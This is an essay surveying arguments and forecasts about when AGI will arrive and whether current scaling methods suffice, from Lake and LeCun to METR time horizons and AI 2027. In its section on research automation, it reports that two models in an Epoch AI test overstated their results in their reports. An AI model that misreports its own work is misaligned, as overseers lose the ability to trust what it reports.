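In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that neural networks mostly recognised patterns, while people build models of what causes what. Even infants expect that solid objects won't pass through each other and that people have goals. Starting with this knowledge lets people learn from fewer examples and work out what would happen in situations they have never seen.

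One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind program practised for about 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two. The person could also have switched at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, but the program would have had to relearn the game.

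Later programs weakened this example. In 2021, EfficientZero reached a median of 109% of the human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It had no built-in intuitive physics, but it learned a model of each game and used it to plan. The result supports the idea that models help, but casts doubt on whether people have to build in the starting knowledge. Today's language models can also accept a new goal in one sentence.

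AAAI's chapter on embodied AI suggests that learning from text and video isn't enough. A system that only reads or watches learns which things go together, while one that acts can change something and see what follows. For instance, umbrellas and wet streets go together in photographs, but opening an umbrella on a dry day shows that umbrellas don't make streets wet. The chapter also points out that writers leave out the everyday knowledge they assume everybody shares.

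This is a good argument for letting machines act, but not necessarily for giving them bodies. Even according to the chapter, a body isn't strictly necessary for learning causes. A language model that changes a line of code and runs the program is also doing an experiment. Three-quarters of the respondents who chose this topic agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research, a much weaker claim than that AGI requires it.

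### World models learned from video

LeCun also thinks language models learn too little about the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a machine built around a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the machine's own actions. The machine could then compare several plans before carrying one out.

Predicting a video pixel by pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's network instead turns the present scene and the later scene into short numerical summaries, $s_x$ and $s_y$, and learns to predict the later summary from the earlier one. Training makes this quantity small:

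$$D\bigl(s_y,\;P(s_x,a,z)\bigr).$$

$P$ is the prediction, $a$ is the machine's action, $z$ stands for whatever the present scene does not determine, and $D$ measures how far the prediction is from the truth. The network could make $D$ zero by giving every scene the same summary, so the training method has to prevent that.

In a March 2024 interview LeCun supported his view with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 megabytes a second, which makes about $10^{15}$ bytes. The text used to train a large language model came to about $2\times10^{13}$ bytes, so the child has seen some 50 times as much data. But what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so much of this data is repetition. People who are blind from birth also grow up to reason well, so the quantity of visual data can't be essential.

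LeCun had a mathematical argument against language models too. If each word (strictly, each word fragment) has a chance $e$ of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, then an answer of $n$ words is right with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If each word had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 words would be entirely right only 37% of the time. This argument has held up poorly because reasoning models often go back and correct mistakes, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more.

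Yann LeCun's approach has had some success. In June 2025 his group at Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a model trained on over a million hours of internet video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could guide a robot arm in laboratories it had never seen, and it succeeded in picking up and placing unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive after so little robot data, though its abilities are far narrower than those of language models.

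*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on LeCun's side. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, developed from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text.

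Current models are still weak at visual perception, and longer reasoning doesn't fix this. But the results don't show that LeCun's design would do better, since training the same kind of model on more or better images might fix the same errors.

### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects that language models don't learn from what happens to them. People in a new job improve because they see the results of what they do. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that a language model learns from human writing what a person would say, not what will happen in the world.

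Although supporters of scaling often cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. He argued in the essay that general methods which make use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, and a language model starts from a huge amount of human knowledge.

Experiments suggest that standard neural networks have trouble learning indefinitely. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each of which required it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to 77% on the last one, roughly what a much simpler linear network achieves. The network had become worse at learning new tasks, and wasn't just forgetting old ones. The researchers prevented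 the decline by regularly resetting a few of the network's least-used units. Such a simple fix suggests that this is an engineering problem rather than proof that neural networks are a dead end.

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models before release, so the models do learn from experience to some extent. Voss reports that released models still plateau on a task fairly quickly, while people continue to adapt. Sutton's objection still applies, but fewer people seem to regard it as a reason to think AGI is far off. Patel, who had considered it the main obstacle, now gives much earlier dates for AGI than he did in 2025.

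### New skills from a few examples

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks most tests of AI don't measure intelligence. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. By this definition, a program that plays excellent chess after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays badly after three games.

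François Chollet made a set of puzzles called ARC to measure the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones is little help. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only about 5% in 2024. For a while, these scores were the best evidence that scaling alone didn't produce the ability to handle something new.

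In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark, or 88% with far more computing power. Chollet, a prominent sceptic, acknowledged that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, though he didn't consider it AGI. Voss quotes a remark by Chollet that the focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. The remark circulated widely in October 2026, but Chollet made it in mid-2024, before the o3 result changed his view.

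The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive worlds without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

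Voss thinks this gap casts doubt on what the higher score measures. But people playing the same game remember what they were just thinking, so the higher score seems fairer for comparison with them. It also shows how much a simple form of memory can help, at least within a single game. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

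Chollet's claim about how quickly machines learn an unfamiliar task is therefore much weaker. The question is still open under his full definition, which also accounts for earlier practice, because Astra had far more practice than any person.

### More computing power or new ideas?

Sutskever's opinion matters because he did so much to advance scaling. In 2023 he argued that predicting the next word well enough requires understanding the reality behind the words. Nick Frosst, who co-founded the AI company Cohere, thinks instead that a system that predicts the next word does something "very different from what you and I do", and that today's technology is "not sufficient" to reach AGI.

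In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that AI was now returning to an age of research. He didn't think a hundred times more scale would transform everything, mainly because models generalise much worse than people do. One of his examples was a coding assistant that fixes a bug and introduces a second, then fixes the second and brings back the first. He compared such a model to a student who has practised for 10,000 hours for programming contests, and wins them, but would make a worse colleague than a talented student who practised for 100. Sutskever's view calls for some caution because he now runs a company that raises money from investors for new research, but it also contradicts the strategy that made him famous.

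Voss reports a more practical argument from Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware. In December 2025 he predicted that progress would stall by 2027, because better chips cost more and more electricity:

| New generation of Nvidia chips | Performance | Power use | Performance per unit of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere to Hopper | 3 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Hopper to Blackwell | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |

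The last column follows from the other two. The Blackwell chips also take up twice the area. Two steps are limited evidence of a trend, and companies can still buy more chips or find better algorithms. So far, progress shows no sign of stalling. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

Sutskever's claim would matter less if AI systems could find the missing ideas themselves. Epoch AI (2026) tested something close to this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method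 and still didn't fully solve the task. This is only one task, but it supports Sutskever's view that good research ideas are still scarce.

### The case that existing methods are enough

People at the leading companies have mostly been more confident. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic argued in May 2025 that existing methods could automate most white-collar work within about five years, even without better algorithms, as long as companies collected enough data about each job. Hassabis took a middle position in December 2025, saying that scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and could be "the entirety of the AGI system", but that he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary.

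The oldest evidence for this side is the regular way in which language models improve. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a model's loss $L$ (its average error in predicting text) falls with the amount of computing $C$ used in training, roughly as

$$L\propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Ten times as much computing reduces the loss by about 11%. This pattern held over a huge range of sizes, which gave companies good reason to expect that bigger models would be better. But the returns are small, and by this formula halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing. Sceptics and supporters can both cite the curve, because it doesn't show how low the loss has to be for a machine to do a particular job.

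Reinforcement learning gives models a second way to improve. *Will scaling work*, a 2023 essay, explains why this became practical only when models were already fairly good. Suppose a model completes a long proof once in 100 attempts. Rewarding that attempt makes similar ones more likely, so the success rate might rise to 10 in 100 and then 90, after which the model can start on something harder. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would almost never get a reward to learn from. Reinforcement learning also helps with the shortage of text, since the model produces its own training material.

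The method works best where a computer can check the answer, which fits the results of 2026 fairly well. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. This result is hard to reconcile with Chollet's older description of language models as systems that retrieve and recombine what they have seen, unless recombining includes most of what mathematicians do. Testing a new training method takes expensive experiments instead of a quick check, which may partly explain why the models in Epoch AI's test did so much worse.

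Success in mathematics doesn't show that machines learn as efficiently as people. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI needed about 10,000 agents and 88 hours to produce the solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that it published in September. That is about a century of continuous work for a single agent. This inefficiency may not matter to a company with enough computers, but it could matter a lot in a job with few examples and no way to check the answers.

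The two sides also disagree less than it seems, because they mean different things by AGI. Douglas and Bricken expect companies to collect data about one job after another, and their argument would hold even if the models weren't generally intelligent. Sutton and Chollet want a machine that can learn a job nobody prepared it for. Nilsson drew the same distinction in 2005. Existing methods could therefore produce systems that meet a definition of AGI based on jobs but not the sceptics' definition.

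### The Stanford panel of November 2026

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the state of AI. Its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026) lists the report's twelve main conclusions in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. None of the twelve gives a date for AGI or a judgment on whether current methods can reach it.

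In the *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but thinks the approach is running into limits of data and computing power. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. This resembles the doubts in the AAAI survey, but letting a model reason for longer also uses more computing power, at a different stage, so the change could be described as either the end of scaling or its next form.

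The panel is more impressed by AI's general ability than AAAI's respondents were. Its chair, Michael Wooldridge, said that "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. The panel says AI is already transforming fields that people had thought beyond its reach, including mathematics and software development. It admits that few people foresaw in 2021 where AI would be now, and expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continues.

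Some of AI100's twelve panellists had worked on earlier studies of expert opinion, so the panel is not a fresh sample. Wooldridge had been on the AAAI panel, Peter Norvig had contributed to the AGI chapter of its report, and Toby Walsh had run the 2017 survey of AI and robotics researchers.

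## How the forecasts compare with what happened

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The data didn't support the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of the 55 dates that could be checked fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan. There was more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since 34 of the 95 dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had clustered in much the same way, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected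 that newer forecasts suffered from the same errors.

Predicting the same wait in every decade isn't necessarily an error, though. If the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, as in the toy model of McCarthy's position, forecasters in 1970 and 2010 should give the same number of years. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats the similarity between old and new predictions as only weak evidence that forecasters ignore what they learn.

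The best-known finding, that experts' dates looked just like laypeople's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the spreadsheet had no column for experts. The two men had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Brooks, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

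| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table doesn't show which group was more accurate. The database also seems to count Michie's 1972 poll of 67 scientists as one prediction, which gives a lot of weight to people who volunteered their views.

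### Eight tasks with dates

The AI Impacts surveys allow a more direct check, because respondents dated narrow tasks as well as AGI. The table shows when they expected a 50% chance of each. The dates for the truck driver's job and the 2016 tasks come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

| Task | Survey | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | 2019, roughly: the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker |
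| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not clearly met: robots fold laundry in demonstrations, but usually more slowly |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023, with GPT-4 |
| Do a truck driver's whole job | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet: driverless trucks run only on selected routes |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | 2025: DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper |
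| Install the wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet |
| Prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal | 2023 | 2045 | 2026, with the disproof of Erdős's conjecture |
| Solve a famous open mathematics problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026, with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution |

Some of these outcomes are judgement calls. In 2023, four years after Pluribus beat professional poker players, AI Impacts was still asking when AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker, and nobody has entered a program in that tournament.

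Only three of the eight forecast dates in the table have come. The poker program arrived one year early, the essay arrived three years early, and the laundry robot is late. That's a reasonable record for 50% forecasts, since about half of the tasks should arrive after their median date. The other five tasks can only have arrived early or not arrived yet, so the table doesn't show that experts nearly always guess too late.

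Forecasts with distant median dates are better judged by how likely they made an early result. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey. If the chance of success were the same every year, a median wait of about 29 years would imply a 4% chance of a solution within 21 months. Respondents may have given the early years a higher or lower probability than that, but the solution was clearly a big surprise.

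Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, and that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given such progress a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

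The two physical tasks from 2016 that AI has not yet achieved are laundry and truck driving. Researchers expected laundry too early, and their median date for truck driving is about a year away. The forecasts that were much too late were all about mathematics.

### How METR measures a time horizon

LEAP's panellists have also forecast time horizons, which METR measures in skilled people's working time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the time for some tasks that lack reliable human results. An AI system then tries each task six times.

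METR fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the system's chance of success is roughly

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and $b$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 80% gives the 80% time horizon:

$$t_{80}=h\times 4^{-1/b}.$$

A system with a 50% horizon of eight hours and $b=1$ would have an 80% horizon of two hours. News reports often quote the 50% horizon without stating the success rate.

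A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the AI with a person new to the project, such as a freelancer, because a long-serving employee would already know things that the task description leaves out.

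Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 50% horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

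The old tasks had become too easy. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, but by May it was warning that any measurement of a time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error of that size, the true value of the 27-hour horizon could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

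Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons may have come from passing through this range, where difficulty barely rises. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, so this objection applies less to the growth since 2025.

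### A forecast that took three weeks to come close

When LEAP's eighth round opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

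The experts' forecast was a sensible extension of the long-term trend. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. Horizons had recently been growing faster, and the experts seem to have expected a return to that average.

They also made a longer-range forecast at the same time, which may prove less accurate. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Growing from three hours and six minutes to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, or about five months at 3.6 months per doubling. The 80% horizon would therefore reach eight hours around October 2026 if it grows as fast as the 50% horizon, and METR has found the two trends very similar.

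Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in mid-January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous model. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked "much too conservative". METR's November figure of up to 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks, but it is close to Cotra's original number, which suggests that Cotra dismissed the forecast too soon.

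### Todd's comparison of four groups

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concluded in October 2026 that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

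Todd had joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, so he was scoring his own forecasts as well as other people's. These are the main ones he made there, which he describes as formal but rushed:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics questions | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
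| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On course in October |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high |

Todd had expected more progress on both tests than most of the panel did, and AI still beat his forecasts by a wide margin. AI's score on FrontierMath nearly reached his 2030 figure more than three years early.

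Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected test scores to rise by a similar number of points each year. Low scores tend instead to grow by a similar multiple, so going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%, and a negligible score can be only a few doublings from a respectable one. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

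His ranking of the groups deserves some caution. He chose which forecasts to compare, and his finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI supports an article he published in March 2025, which argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and which some readers dismissed as hype. But he lists his own misses in detail, including the embarrassing 7% for mathematics, and the LEAP results independently support him. His claim about company heads is the hardest to check, because they make many statements and attach probabilities to few of them.

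Forecasts did less badly outside the tests. Most panellists had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, not far below the actual 5.7%. Revenue forecasts were further off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

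### The authors of AI 2027 grade it

*AI 2027* was one of the most aggressive scenarios of 2025 and one of the easiest to check, because it made many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantities it had forecast was about 65% as fast as predicted. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. At 65%, an event that the scenario placed a year after its publication would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16.

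The average combines some very different results. In the scenario, AI's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario.

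A forecast's grade can depend a lot on the grader's choices. Progress in time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the team's model at the time, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on their published graph, which contained an error. The averaging method also matters. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories before combining them, and got 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction separately, which they consider a worse method, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They published the full list of predictions so that readers can recalculate the score.

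If progress had continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario fits into 2027, would have lasted from late 2027 to mid-2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo still rated AI's help with research as behind schedule. But by November METR had estimated Anthropic's pace, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

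One scenario predicted somewhat faster progress in its first year than occurred, but it was still more accurate than most forecasts of 2025. Its boldest claims are about 2027, and its accurate predictions of revenue and test scores don't show that those claims will come true.

### Products and jobs

Forecasts of what AI would do outside the laboratory have more often been too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none at the end of that year. In 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, but few researchers thought AI had reached that level by then.

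Amodei came closer. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was already true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but not across the software industry as a whole. His forecast was better than a plain miss, but people who took it to be about programmers in general were misled.

Hinton made the most famous early forecast about a profession at a conference in Toronto in 2016, when he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

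That defence is partly fair, because software now reads some kinds of scan very well. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, talk to other doctors and answer for mistakes. Hinton's error was to give career advice about a whole job based on a forecast about one task. The AI Impacts respondents treated jobs and tasks separately, and expected the automation of every occupation to come decades after the automation of every task.

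Among forecasters who expect slow progress, Rodney Brooks has kept the longest public record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In most of them he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and in some that it would happen "by" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) thinks the predictions have held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had found them gloomy.

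He was right, for instance, that electric cars wouldn't make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, since their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as that next big thing, though he admits he had no idea what it would be when he made the prediction, and language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

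In mid-2026, Brooks graded several of his predictions before their deadlines in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). He is confident that no robot will help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He hasn't seen a reliable demonstration of even one. He now thinks he was far too optimistic about research funding and that such robots are much further off.

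A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so Brooks can be right about a technology that never arrives. He acknowledges this about his predictions for people on Mars, which he expects to be able to mark as "not wrong".

Definitions matter even more. Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off, even within a limited area. Waymo already offers roughly this service in San Francisco. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company gives more than half a million rides a week across its cities. Brooks considers the prediction undecided because Waymo's staff can instruct the cars remotely, for example to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open.

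Brooks has a point about cost, since a taxi that needs a lot of human help may never make money. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much the cars relied on that help. The cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions. But a passenger who read his prediction in 2018 would probably say it had failed.

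### From benchmarks to AGI

Wrong AGI forecasts have tended to be too early and wrong mathematics forecasts too late, partly because of when they are being checked. By most definitions AGI hasn't arrived, so the only AGI forecasts that can have been proved wrong so far are those whose dates have passed, like the fifteen that Armstrong and Sotala counted. A forecast that AI would solve a famous problem in 2054 could have been proved wrong by now only if AI had already solved it. Neither record directly tests whether AGI is more likely to arrive in the early 2030s, as the AI safety leaders think, or in the late 2050s, as LEAP's experts do.

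The recent errors are still a reason to revise AGI forecasts somewhat. Forecasters who based their dates on AI's progress in mathematics and programming underestimated its speed, and should now expect AGI sooner. The FrontierMath results matter much less to forecasters who expected a long wait because robots are clumsy or companies are slow to change.

The late forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's main tasks are also closer to one mistake than to three. All three tests use problems with answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such problems, so a forecaster who underestimated reinforcement learning would have been too late on all of them.

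In METR's November tests, the models did worse on tasks without checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such tasks, according to Kinniment and colleagues, but automating AI research requires a model that can choose good questions, and the test designs show that these models can't do that yet.

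The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares projections from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. The trend implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than projected between June and October.

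These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from a general index of AI ability, not a METR measurement, and real work includes requests that nobody could fulfil. Employees know their projects well, so a job that takes one of them ten minutes might take METR's newcomer much longer. But METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI does worse on messy ones, so the direction of Naam's result is believable even if the size isn't. The slow growth matters more for forecasting than the gap does. If it continues, the doubling every 3.6 months describes only progress on tests, and the date when AI can do most jobs will depend on a slower trend that outsiders have only just begun to see.

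A small experiment by Epoch AI also found a gap between models' test scores and their performance on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.
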